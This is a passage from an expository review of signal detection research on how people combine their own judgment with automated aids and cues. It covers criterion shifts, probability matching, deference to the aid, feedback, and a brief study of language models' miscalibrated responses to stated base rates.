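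The alarm rate can give early warning of a change because it can be tracked without knowing which parts are faulty. On the line with 10% faulty parts and an aid with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, the lamp lights for 17% of parts. If this rises to 25%, one possible explanation is that 21% of parts are now faulty, in which case both criteria should fall by the same amount and the shift should stay at 3.6. Another is that the aid's false-alarm rate has risen to 19%, in which case the shift should shrink to 2.8. Finding out which has happened requires checking some of the parts.

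Averaging over the possible hit and false-alarm rates gives the best expected result for a single decision, but an observer who can't put probabilities on the aid's current state may prefer a guarantee. Suppose the aid's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 75% and its errors are independent of the inspector's. As before, the two kinds of part are equally common and the costs are equal, so an inspector with d'H = 1 working alone is right 69.1% of the time.

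| Inspector's shift | Accuracy if the aid is 60% accurate | Accuracy if the aid is 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (best for a 60% aid) | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| 2.20 (best for a 75% aid) | 67.7% | 77.7% |

With the smaller shift, the inspector does better across the whole range than when working alone. The larger shift gives better results than the smaller one if the aid is at its best, but worse results than having no aid if the aid has deteriorated.

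Byun and Wilder ask when such a guarantee is possible if the errors may also be correlated. In their model, the person knows how the AI's predictions relate to their own but not how well they track the truth. In the notation used here, their condition is that the lowest plausible d'A exceeds the highest plausible ρ times d'H. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, any positive minimum d'A is enough. If they are positively correlated, the required minimum rises in proportion to the observer's sensitivity. For an inspector with d'H = 2 and a correlation that might be as high as 0.5, an aid whose d'A could be as low as 1 offers no guaranteed gain.

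## Do people shift their criteria as far as the rule says?

People usually shift their criteria in the right direction, but in most experiments they shift them only a third to three quarters as far as they should. They also keep shifting them in response to cues that carry no information, for which the best shift is zero. The evidence comes from laboratories, where experimenters set the cue's hit and false-alarm rates and can therefore calculate the best shift.

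### Lights and tones

In their second experiment with lights and tones, Kinchla and colleagues used three lights. The tone came in the first interval on three quarters of the trials with one light, on half of those with another and on a quarter of those with the third. Ten students did 360 trials a day for 20 days, and the correct button lit up after every trial. The experimenters had adjusted the noise beforehand so that each student got about 75% right.

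Kinchla and colleagues analyzed the answers with a threshold model, which, unlike the account used so far, has no scale of weaker and stronger evidence. The student either detects the tone, with probability s, and answers correctly, or detects nothing and guesses. A guess is "first interval" with probability g, which can differ for each light. The student therefore answers "first" with probability s + (1 − s)g if the tone came first, and with probability (1 − s)g if it came second. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives s, and either probability then gives g.

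| | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the tone in the first interval | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| "First" answers when the tone came first | 84% | 59% | 44% |
| "First" answers when the tone came second | 59% | 32% | 20% |
| Detection probability, s | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Guessing bias, g | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

These are averages over the last ten days. The detection probability did not differ consistently between the lights, so the lights changed how the students guessed but not how well they heard.

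A student who detects nothing can use only the light, and should always guess the more likely interval. That means a g of 1 for the first light and 0 for the third. No student did this, even after thousands of trials. On average, the students guessed "first" about as often as the tone came first with that light, which is called probability matching. Individual students varied widely, with g for the first light ranging from 0.58 to 0.87. Four students went further than matching with both informative lights, and three stayed closer to 0.5.

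Matching lowers accuracy. On trials with the first or third light, a student who ignored the tone and always followed the light would have been right 75% of the time. The students averaged 72%, and nine of the ten scored below 75%. According to the threshold model, a student who answered correctly after detecting the tone and otherwise followed the light would have been right 81% of the time.

Applying the normal-curve formulas to the same averages gives the students a d' of about 0.7 and puts their cutoffs for the first and third lights 1.1 apart, so ln β shifted by 0.8. Together, the two lights act like a cue that is right 75% of the time, for which the best shift is 2.2. The students therefore shifted just over a third as far as they should have. The two models differ in what they assume a listener hears on a difficult trial, but under both, the students gave the lights too little weight.

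The biases also developed slowly. In the first experiment, ten days after the lights became informative, g had reached only 0.62 for one light and 0.40 for the other. The difference seemed to persist for at least two days after the lights stopped being informative.

Ingleby (1974) also combined sounds with a visual cue. Meyer and Kuchar describe his three experiments, which varied how easy the sound was to detect, how valid the cue was and where the cue's threshold lay. Listeners used different criteria with and without the cue, but the difference was clearly smaller than optimal. In one condition with a highly valid cue, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and give the cue more weight, even though the sound alone was the better source. People therefore often shift their criteria too little, but not always.

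### Responses to worthless warnings

In Murrell's (1977) search for a longer line, people again used two cutoffs that were too close together. The next experiments also tested a warning unrelated to the state of the world. Maltz and Meyer (2001) and Meyer (2001) simulated a factory in which participants decided whether to run production after seeing a continuous display and a red or green light. According to Meyer and Kuchar, participants gave more weight to a more diagnostic light, but generally less than they should have. They continued to respond to the light when it was uninformative.

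Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, varied the validity and position of warnings given to students. The students' performance improved during the experiment, but they were still responding to worthless warnings at the end. They found these particularly hard to ignore when the warning was integrated with the display they were judging. A warning's position was unrelated to its validity, so an ideal observer would ignore a worthless warning wherever it appeared.

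Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) tested whether people rely more on a cue when the task takes more effort. Participants judged whether items on a screen were intact or faulty from patterns of light and dark areas. The experimenters reduced the contrast to make the task more effortful, and they gave the cues either medium or high validity. Meyer and Kuchar report that contrast did not affect how strongly participants responded to the cues. Validity did, but less than the rule requires.

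Meyer and Kuchar conclude that, overall, people give too little weight to valid aids and too much to aids with little or no validity. If so, the average shift should be about right for some weakly valid cue in between. An experiment that used only such a cue could make people look like ideal observers.

### An aid that is right 93% of the time

In the most detailed test, which used an informative aid, Bartlett and McCarley asked participants to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into blue and orange strains. Each sample was an image of blue and orange dots, about 52% of them in the dominant color. Participants sorted 100 images alone and 100 with the automated aid, after practicing both. The aid's verdict appeared for one second before each image. The instructions said the aid was 93% accurate, and participants learned after each image whether they had been right.

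Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with about 36 participants each. They excluded five more people who could barely tell the images apart. In the second experiment, the aid gave only its verdict, "blue" or "orange". In the first and third, it added a number that was higher when its evidence was stronger. In the third, participants also gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for an error.

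Without the aid, participants sorted about 84% of the images correctly, which corresponds to a d' of about 2. With it, they sorted about 90% correctly. The aid alone was right 93% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. An ideal observer with the same sensitivity as the participants would have reached almost 95% with the aid.

The participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The cutoffs for the aid's two verdicts were 1.26 apart in the first experiment, 1.33 in the second and 1.27 in the third. For an aid with this accuracy, the best shift in ln β is 5.2, so an observer with d' = 2 should place the cutoffs 2.6 apart.

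Each participant saw only about seven wrong verdicts, so the estimates of their individual cutoffs are imprecise. To reduce this problem, Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a model to all the participants together. The estimated average cutoffs were −0.54 and 0.60, again about half as far apart as the best values of −1.19 and 1.19.

The strength number made no measurable difference. In principle, it gave participants the aid's full reading, which would allow a combined sensitivity of 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the verdict alone. But the aid raised d' by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with the number and by 0.55 in the one without it. The points had no clear effect either.

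### Other strategies that look like a small shift

A participant who tends to agree with the aid will seem to have two criteria, whatever their actual method. Someone who sometimes copies the aid without looking at the image, for example, will answer "orange" more often after the aid says "orange". If a researcher then calculates a separate cutoff for each verdict, the two will differ even though the person never moved a threshold. Bartlett and McCarley therefore compared the ideal pair of criteria with several other strategies:

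- **Best decides.** The more sensitive of the two, person or aid, makes every decision.
- **Coin flip.** If person and aid agree, that is the answer. If they disagree, the person chooses between them at random.
- **Probability matching.** The person sides with the aid in a disagreement with a probability equal to the aid's accuracy, here 93%.

If a person is right 84% of the time and an aid is right 93% of the time, the pair is right 93% of the time under best decides, the same as the aid. Under coin flip, the pair's hit and false-alarm rates are each the average of the person's and the aid's, so the pair is right about 89% of the time. Under probability matching, the rates are also averaged, but the aid's rates have a weight of 0.93 and the person's have a weight of 0.07, so the pair is right just under 93% of the time.

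The next table compares each strategy with the combined data from the three experiments. The second column shows how far the strategy's predicted aided sensitivity was above or below the observed sensitivity. The third shows the distance between the cutoffs that a researcher would calculate from the answers the strategy would produce. For the participants, that distance was about 1.3.

| Strategy | Error in predicted sensitivity | Predicted distance between cutoffs |
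|---|---|---|
| Ideal pair of criteria | +0.69 | 2.7 |
| Best decides | +0.29 | infinite if the aid is better |
| Probability matching | +0.11 | 4.0 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 | 1.7 |

None of the strategies fit both sensitivity and bias. Probability matching came closest on sensitivity but failed badly on bias. Someone using it would side with the aid in almost every disagreement, so their calculated cutoffs should be about three times as far apart as the observed ones. Coin flip came closest on bias, but participants did clearly better than coin flipping would allow. Another rule, answering "orange" whenever either the person or the aid does, overestimated sensitivity by 0.46.

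Bartlett and McCarley then let some of the strategies vary. In one model, each participant had two criteria that could lie anywhere. In another, each participant deferred to the aid in a fixed proportion of disagreements, from none to all. The models fitted almost equally well, scoring 2,375 and 2,374, while the "Best decides" strategy scored 2,652. Lower scores are better on this index, and a difference of three to seven counts as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model.

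Bartlett and McCarley tentatively favor the two-criteria model. The alternative model, in which each person gives way to the aid at a fixed rate, fitted well only if participants' rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as though they had no common tendency. Under the two-criteria model, participants consistently shifted too little. This argument rests on plausibility, but the models also differ in their predictions. A person with two criteria overrules the aid mostly when an image is clear, while a person who gives way at a fixed rate is no more likely to overrule it on a clear image than on a doubtful one. Bartlett and McCarley suggest testing these predictions by varying signal strength.

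Until then, it is safest to treat "half the best shift" as a description of participants' answers, which may not describe how they reached them. Designers can still use probability matching to roughly forecast aided sensitivity, as Bartlett and McCarley recommend, even though participants were probably not using that strategy.

### Better aids, larger shortfalls

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable to see how the shortfall depends on validity. Only the two more reliable aids improved performance. But people using the 60% aid performed close to the optimum for that aid, while people using the better aids fell far below the optimum for theirs.

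Much of this irony arises because a weak aid can improve accuracy only slightly. An observer with d' = 2 is right 84.1% of the time alone. The best shift would raise this to 84.6% with a 60% aid, 90.7% with an 85% aid and 96.7% with a 96% aid. Ignoring the aid therefore loses half a percentage point with the 60% aid and more than 12 with the 96% aid. Near-optimal performance with a 60% aid does not prove that people shifted by the right amount, because almost any small shift would have given nearly the same score.

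*Leaving money on the table* varied both task difficulty and the aid's reliability. Aided performance was below the optimum in every condition. The shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the most difficult task, and the loss of accuracy was substantial.

The cutoffs should be further apart when the task is harder. With the 93% aid, they should be 2.6 apart at d' = 2 and 5.2 apart at d' = 1. An observer who kept them 1.3 apart in both tasks would shift half as far as the rule says in the easier task and only a quarter as far in the harder one.

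Douer and Meyer measured the cutoffs that students used in the experiment with rectangles. Each student did 100 trials with each of the two aids (69% and 87% accurate) and got feedback after every trial. The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for learning. Four in ten items were defective.

| Observer and aid | Best distance between cutoffs | Actual distance | Best aided d' | Actual aided d' |
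|---|---|---|---|---|
| d'H = 1, d'A = 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| d'H = 1, d'A = 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| d'H = 2.3, d'A = 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| d'H = 2.3, d'A = 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The less sensitive students with the better aid fell furthest short of the rule. Their cutoffs were 2.0 apart instead of 3.9. Their aided sensitivity was 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the colored square. They had still noticed the aid's quality, since students in both groups rated the better aid 5.4 on a seven-point scale and the weaker one 3.9.

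With the weaker aid, the more sensitive students set their cutoffs exactly the right distance apart on average, but their aided sensitivity was 2.1, when the best possible was 2.3. Some students may have shifted too far and others not far enough, which could still produce the right average. The students may also have judged the heights less precisely than the design assumed.

### Cues about remembered words

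The same shortfall appears when the evidence comes from memory. In the first of two experiments in *Metacognitive Awareness and Adaptive Recognition Biases* (Selmeczy and Dobbins, 2012), students studied lists of 100 words and then tried to pick them out from 100 new ones. On some trials, the message "Likely Old" or "Likely New" appeared one second before the word. The students knew these messages were right 75% of the time. Here an old word is the signal, and the evidence is how familiar the word seems.

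Before some tests, the students had judged whether each word was abstract or concrete, which leaves a strong memory. Before others, they had only checked whether its first and last letters were in alphabetical order, which leaves a weak one. Without a cue, d' was 2.09 for the strong memories and 0.91 for the weak ones. The cutoffs for the two messages were 0.48 apart when memory was strong and 0.88 apart when it was weak, so the students did rely more on the cues when their memory was poor. But the best distances would have been about 1.05 and 2.4.

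In the second experiment, the students saw the number 65 or 85 next to each cue, which was the percentage of cues of that kind that were right. Their d' without a cue was 1.20. Their cutoffs were 0.54 apart for the 65% cues and 0.83 apart for the 85% cues, when the best distances were about 1.0 and 2.9. They were right on 79% of the trials with 85% cues, so here too they would have done better by copying the cue. With the 65% cues, they were right on 73% of the trials, and even an ideal observer would have reached only 75%. Half of the students in each experiment received feedback on every answer, but the feedback had no detectable effect on their shifts.

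Multiplying the distances between cutoffs by the observer's d' puts these experiments on a common scale. The shares in the last column are calculated from unrounded values where those are available.

| Task | Observer's d' | Cue's accuracy | Best shift in ln β | Actual shift | Share of the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones | 0.7 | 75% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Words, weak memory | 0.9 | 75% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 36% |
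| Words, strong memory | 2.1 | 75% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 46% |
| Words, 65% cues | 1.2 | 65% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 52% |
| Words, 85% cues | 1.2 | 85% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 29% |
| Rectangles | 1.0 | 69% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 75% |
| Rectangles | 1.0 | 87% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Rectangles | 2.3 | 69% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Rectangles | 2.3 | 87% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 65% |
| Colored dots | 2.0 | 93% | 5.2 | 2.6 | 50% |

In every task tested with two cues of different accuracy, people shifted their criteria further for the more accurate cue, but made a smaller share of the best shift. For remembered words, for example, the best shift nearly triples when cue accuracy rises from 65% to 85%, while the students' shift grew by about half.

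With the same cue, more sensitive observers also made a larger share of the best shift, both with rectangles and with words. Under the rule, the less sensitive students should set their cutoffs 2.3 times as far apart as the more sensitive ones, but they set them only 1.7 to 1.8 times as far apart in all three comparisons. This fits the finding in *Leaving money on the table* that people fall furthest short on the hardest task.

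Differences between tasks are harder to interpret. The share was 50% for the 93% accurate aid with colored dots but only 29% for the 85% accurate cues with words, so accuracy can't be the only influence. The experiments also differed in their payoffs, practice and instructions. In Bang and Rahnev's experiment with striped patches, the share rose from 41% to 73% simply because the cue came after the patches instead of before them. All these figures are calculated from group averages, so we can infer little from them about any one person.

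### An aid that calls most items defective

The total shift may not show whether the error comes after red signals or after green ones. In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave 30 less sensitive students (d'H = 1) two aids that were equally sensitive (d'A = 2.3) but had different thresholds. One was the neutral aid from the first experiment. The other had a very lenient threshold and showed red for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones. Its red signals were right about half the time, and its green signals were right 99% of the time.

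| | Best cutoff | Actual cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral aid, red | −1.95 | −1.0 |
| Neutral aid, green | 1.95 | 1.0 |
| Lenient aid, red | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Lenient aid, green | 4.6 | 0.6 |

With the neutral aid, the students shifted their cutoff about half as far as the best shift in each direction, as in the first experiment. With the lenient aid, their total shift was 0.7 instead of 5.0. Nearly all of the shortfall came after a green signal, where their cutoff was 0.6 instead of 4.6. A student using 4.6 would almost never overrule a green signal, while a student using 0.6 rejects about 14% of the intact items that the aid has correctly passed.

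After red, the students came close to the best cutoff, but this was a less demanding test because the lenient aid's red signal is weak evidence and calls for only a small shift. They moved their cutoff by 0.1 after red and by 0.6 after green, so they treated green as the stronger signal, but they gave it far less weight than an almost conclusive signal deserves.

The lenient aid showed green on only about a fifth of the trials, so the students used a nearly correct cutoff most of the time. Douer and Meyer therefore warn that the distance between cutoffs can mislead when one output is much more common than the other. By that measure, the students did far worse with the lenient aid than with the neutral one, for which their cutoffs were 2.0 apart instead of the ideal 3.9. But when the lenient aid showed red, their cutoff was only 0.3 from its best value, while with the neutral aid it was about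 0.95 away for both outputs.

### Language models and stated base rates

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) ran a related test on language models, using base rates instead of cues. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, after reading that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Unlike a cue, this figure was the same for every text in a condition. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer's log odds should rise by 2.77. Six models that had received only their initial training shifted by 6% to 51% of this amount. After the further training that turns such models into assistants, five of the six shifted too far, moving 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Their log odds had also become more extreme generally, and the size of the overshoot depended on the wording. One model's shift fell from 10.7 to 5.6 when the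 sentence giving the base rate named the share of human texts first.

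## Why do people fall short, and what helps?

### Sluggish beta

People also move their criterion too little when they have no aid. If faults become rarer or false alarms more serious, they raise their threshold, but usually not far enough. When the best threshold is low, they set theirs too high. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the criterion. Meyer and Kuchar list examples from early laboratory experiments, visual inspection, the reading of dental images and military target detection. Underusing a cue could be another example of a weak response to any change in the odds.

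People may shift too little because they distort probabilities, for example by treating an 85% chance as closer to even. Their shifts indicate how large the distortion would have to be. In the memory experiment with numbered cues, the students shifted for the 85% cues as far as an ideal observer would for cues that were right 62% of the time. The equivalent was 58% for the 65% cues and 79% for the 93% aid with colored dots.

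However, a fixed distortion of the cue's accuracy does not fit all the results. In the experiment with rectangles, students with a d' of 1 responded to an 87% accurate aid as if it were 73% accurate, while students with a d' of 2.3 responded as if it were 78% accurate. If their only error had been a fixed distortion of the aid's accuracy, the two figures would have been the same.

Another possible cause is that small errors in the shift barely lower a person's score. With a 93% aid and a d' of 2, shifting the threshold only half as far as is best loses about two correct decisions in a hundred. Over 100 trials, luck alone moves a person's score by about 2.5 points in either direction, so participants could hardly tell from their scores that a larger shift would help. But if this were the main cause, people should come closest to the best shift where falling short lowers their score most, and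 the results of *Leaving money on the table* suggest the opposite.

When evidence weakens, people's cutoffs land further from the best position, but part of this increase is arithmetic. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* compared autistic and non-autistic people at seven levels of contrast, in conditions where one answer was more common than the other. Both groups' cutoffs were further from their best positions at lower contrast. Suppose one answer is three times as common as the other, so the best ln β is 1.10, and someone always makes half this shift. Their cutoff is wrong by 0.27 at d' = 2 and by 1.10 at d' = 0.5, although they are equally sluggish in both cases. The study confirms that people are sluggish without an aid, but the growing error doesn't prove that they become more so as the evidence weakens.

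If people fall short because they lose little by misplacing the threshold, higher stakes should help. Awarding points in Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment had no clear effect, though larger rewards might do more. A tendency to shift the threshold only part of the way also can't explain why people respond to worthless cues, because the ideal shift for those cues is zero.

### Shifting a criterion or sometimes obeying the aid

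A person who obeys the aid on some trials and ignores it on others will respond to a worthless aid too. If the task is tested at only one level of difficulty, this habit is hard to distinguish from shifting the criterion too little, but the two lead to different errors when the task becomes easier.

Two inspectors each have d' = 1 and an aid that is 69% accurate. The first uses the ideal cutoff of −0.81 when the lamp is lit, and so discards 62% of the intact parts that light it. The second keeps a neutral cutoff but obeys the lamp without looking on 45% of trials, and so also discards 62%. If better lighting raises both inspectors' d' to 3, the first still requires the same likelihood ratio, but most intact parts now look clearly intact, so false alarms on these parts fall to 11%. The second inspector's false alarms fall only to 49%, because better lighting doesn't help on the trials when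 the inspector doesn't look.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) used task difficulty in this way in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. In two experiments, participants judged from numerical readings and an automated aid whether a signal was present. The task was easier for some groups because their average readings for signal and noise were further apart. The researchers fitted three models to the answers. In the first, people shifted their criterion too little, and in the second, they deferred to the aid on a subset of trials. The third model, in which they chose at random between these two strategies on every trial, fitted best.

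That model includes the other two as special cases, since a person could choose the same strategy every time. Its flexibility gives it an advantage in fitting any set of answers, so the result is more convincing if other kinds of evidence support it.

Some of that evidence comes from tasks in which checking the aid requires an extra action. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) studied people who searched images for threats while also doing a tracking task on another display. They could accept the aid's answer without looking at the images, and many did on some trials. Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people agreed without checking more often when the aid's predictive values were higher. Agreeing without checking can be sensible in these tasks, because checking takes time from other work. Schuler's participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats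 to track better.

Deference also appears when people have only one task. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* reports three experiments with a simulated search task and a 93% reliable aid. Of the models compared, the one closest to people's performance was also the least efficient. In that model, people defer to the aid with a probability of 50%. Performance was similar in all three experiments, which varied how common targets were, how certain people could be about what to look for, and when the aid gave its answer.

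The distinction affects what training should aim for. An inspector with sluggish criteria needs to give the lamp more weight on every part. One who follows the lamp at random needs to look at every part and go against the lamp only when the part's appearance is clear enough.

### Evidence from response times

Response times can show whether people use both sources on the same trial. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) had participants make quick judgments of length with a reliable but imperfect aid. They analyzed the response times with a measure called the survivor interaction contrast.

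The method starts from S(t), the proportion of trials still unanswered at time t. A researcher makes each source either quick or slow to process and measures S(t) for all four combinations. With the speed of the aid first and the speed of the person's own evidence second, the contrast is:

[S(slow, slow) − S(slow, quick)] − [S(quick, slow) − S(quick, quick)]

Suppose a person uses only the aid on a fixed share of trials and only their own evidence on the rest. Slowing their own evidence then delays answers only on the trials where they use it, and by the same amount whether the aid is fast or slow. The two brackets are therefore equal, so the contrast is zero at every time t. If the person processed both sources together, the effect of slowing one would generally depend on the speed of the other, and the contrast would differ from zero at some times.

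The participants' response times matched a process in which they consulted one source at a time and stopped after the first. This was true in all conditions, including those with performance incentives and those in which the aid had failed early in training. But both the aid and the lengths influenced the answers overall, so participants probably relied on the aid in some trials and the lengths in others. They had a reason to stop after one source because the decisions were speeded, and someone with unlimited time might consult both.

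Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked a related question, namely whether an aid makes decisions more efficient at all. Students classified shapes as closer to a circle or to an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50% of the time, which made it worthless. Their measure of efficiency compares the proportion of answers given by time t, F(t), without and with an aid:

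C(t) = ln F(t, unaided) / ln F(t, aided)

For example, if people have answered 50% of trials by 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60% with it, C is 0.69/0.51 = 1.36. A value of 1 means the aid makes no difference, and a value below 1 means it slows people down.

In the first experiment, 36 students used each aid in a separate session and also worked alone. Correct cues did not improve efficiency overall, and incorrect cues reduced it when the shapes were easy. In a second experiment, which mixed the aids at random, incorrect cues reduced efficiency for difficult shapes as well. People who lower the criterion for the answer the aid suggests should give that answer sooner, because they need less evidence for it. The lack of an overall gain suggests that people either shifted little or used the time they saved to read the aid. In both experiments, students were slower with the worthless aid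 than with none.

Together with the model comparisons, these results make it likely that people who seem to shift their criterion half the optimal distance are often switching between sources, though none of the results alone rules out criterion shifts.

### Turning error rates into odds

To use a cue well, an observer must work out how far it changes the odds, which its hit and false-alarm rates do not give directly. Botzer and colleagues note that people work out predictive values more easily from counts, such as "80 of 170 lit lamps were for faulty parts", than from probabilities. They tested whether doing the calculation for people would help, using the quality control task in which 72 engineering students set an aid's threshold.

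The students worked through four batches of 40 products and could change the threshold after every ten. The proportion of faulty products was either 15% or 85%. In two batches the penalty was 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in the other two these penalties were reversed. A third of the students knew only the fault rate and the penalties. Another third also saw the aid's hit and false-alarm rates for every threshold they considered, and the rest saw its predictive values instead.

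Going from 85% faulty products to 15% should have raised the threshold's ln β by 3.5, but the students raised it by 1.9 on average. Students given predictive values came close to the full change. Those given hit and false-alarm rates fell far short, as did those given neither, so the rates were little help. The average loss per product was 8.7 points with predictive values, 9.9 with hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 with neither. Only the difference between having predictive values and having neither was statistically significant.

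The students responded much less to the costs. Making false alarms the more expensive error should have raised ln β by 1.8, but they raised it by less than 0.5. Predictive values did not help. They don't reflect costs, so the students who saw them still had to account for costs themselves, and their settings came closest to those of someone who maximizes correct decisions and ignores what errors cost. The weak response to costs is hard to explain as a general tendency to adjust too little, because the same students made nearly all of the other adjustment.

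These students had no evidence of their own to combine with the cue. When people do have such evidence, knowing the cue's predictive value isn't enough to make them shift their threshold as far as they should. In the memory experiment, the number 85 next to a cue was its predictive value, and students still shifted by only 29% of the best amount. With the colored dots, "93% accurate" was also the predictive value, because both colors were equally common and the aid was equally accurate on both.

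In the task with threats and tracking, Schuler described the aid's reliability to some people with predictive values, to others with frequencies, and to a third group not at all. People who were told the reliability adjusted their behavior slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience. Telling people how often an alarm is right therefore seems useful at the start, particularly when signals are rare, but they still have to learn how strong their own evidence must be to outweigh the alarm.

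Difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that people working with an aid of d' = 3 that estimated its certainty in each answer combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people working together. Human partners don't calculate likelihood ratios for each other either, so something about working with an aid must add to the problem.

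### Misjudging the aid or oneself

People may combine the information reasonably but misjudge how good the aid is or how good they are. A common hypothesis is that people follow the aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise follow their own judgment. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested this with 80 students, who used the lengths of bars to judge whether products were faulty.

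Working alone, the students had an average d' of 1.79. Half then used a better aid, with a d' of 2.6 and predictive values of 90%, and the other half used a weaker one, with a d' of 1.05 and predictive values of 70%. Everyone received feedback during training, but in the 200 trials that followed, only half of each group was told after each decision whether it had been right.

On a five-point scale, the students rated their confidence after working alone at 3.5 on average. After training, they rated their trust in the weaker aid at 2.5 and in the better aid at 3.4, although the better aid was clearly more accurate than they were. According to the hypothesis, students with the weaker aid should have worked as if alone, but they still responded to it. The students' confidence did not predict how strongly they used the aids.

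Trust predicted how far students raised their cutoff after an "intact" cue (r = 0.31), but not how far they lowered it after a "faulty" one. The correlation pools data from both aids, and the better aid produced both higher trust and larger shifts, so aid quality could explain some or all of the correlation.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured the shift after each cue separately. The two shifts add up to the distance between the cutoffs, which the next table compares with the best distance. The table also gives the aided sensitivity each of the two strategies would produce at the observed distance, assuming the students and the aid erred independently.

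| | Best distance between cutoffs | Actual distance | Aided d' expected from two cutoffs | Aided d' expected from occasional deference | Actual aided d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid, feedback | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Better aid, no feedback | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Weaker aid, feedback | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Weaker aid, no feedback | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

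With the better aid, students shifted their cutoffs just over half the optimal distance without feedback and nearly all of it with feedback. Aided sensitivity rose from 2.0 to 2.5, still slightly below the aid's own 2.6. Feedback did not change how much students said they trusted the aid.

With the weaker aid, the distance between the cutoffs was about right, yet the students did worse than they had alone. An ideal observer could have gained from this aid, reaching a d' of about 2.0, although Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored it because it was less sensitive than they were. Occasional deference to the aid explains the loss much better than shifting the cutoffs by the wrong amount does. When the students had no feedback, obeying the aid on 22% of trials and ignoring it on the rest would produce both the observed distance between cutoffs and the observed sensitivity.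 These calculations use group averages, and shared errors or inconsistent cutoffs would also have lowered performance.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork, feeling that they ought to use the aid they have been given but also contribute something themselves. They compare this with an earlier experiment on advice, in which even experts took about 20% of the advice that novices offered, and novices took no more than 40% of the advice from anyone. Similarly, the students who set thresholds for Botzer and colleagues overruled 5 to 10% of the cues, although they had no other information about the individual products. If people fall short because they treat the task as teamwork, designers could tell them which cases the aid should decide and which they should decide themselves.

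People also misjudge an aid's accuracy even when they are told what it is. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which an aid was right 75% of the time, but participants were told it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those told the true figure underestimated the aid, while those told 90% came closer to the truth. Overstating an aid's accuracy would be risky, though, because people who discovered the real figure might stop believing such statements. More accurate beliefs may also not be enough to improve performance. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Merritt and others that found no evidence that people who tracked changes in an aid's reliability more accurately performed better.

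Aids are harder to judge when they are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when each aid had its own session, students were significantly more accurate after correct cues than after incorrect ones when they used the 82% aid, but not when they used the worthless one. This difference between the aids largely disappeared when they appeared in random order, each with its own cartoon figure. Control-room operators who use several alarms of unequal quality are in the second situation.

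Misjudging one's own sensitivity can reduce a shift just as much as misjudging the aid. Suppose an observer knows exactly how accurate the aid is and calculates the right ln β, but believes their own d' is 2 when it is 1. They divide ln β by 2 instead of 1, so their cutoffs are half as far apart as they should be.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found evidence of this kind of overconfidence. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each. They responded too weakly to these probabilities, and when the model was confident, they would have been right more often by simply following it. The researchers compared answers given with and without the probabilities and estimated that people gave about the right weight to the model but too much to their own impressions. An earlier study co-authored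 by Agarwal attributed a similarly weak response to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ between tasks.

Wiczorek and Meyer note that people tend to be more overconfident on difficult tasks, which would help explain why less sensitive observers shift their threshold by a smaller fraction of the optimal amount. But an observer who overestimates their own sensitivity (d') by a fixed factor should shift by the same fraction of the optimal amount for every cue. In the experiments with two cues of different accuracy, people shifted by a smaller fraction for the more accurate cue, so overconfidence can't be the only cause.

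Feedback is the most promising remedy because it can correct people's beliefs about both the aid and themselves, but its record is mixed. Students in the memory experiment shifted their criteria equally far with and without feedback. In the experiments with rectangles or colored dots, people who received feedback after every trial still shifted much less than they should have.

### Graded cues and confidence scores

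People can better judge when to overrule the aid if its cue distinguishes "probably faulty" from "possibly faulty". Swanson reviews several experiments in which such cues helped. Users of a cockpit display made more accurate decisions with graded alerts than with yes-or-no ones, especially when their workload was high. In a driving simulator, drivers did better with a skid or collision warning that grew louder with urgency than with a yes-or-no alarm, partly because the yes-or-no alarm made them react abruptly.

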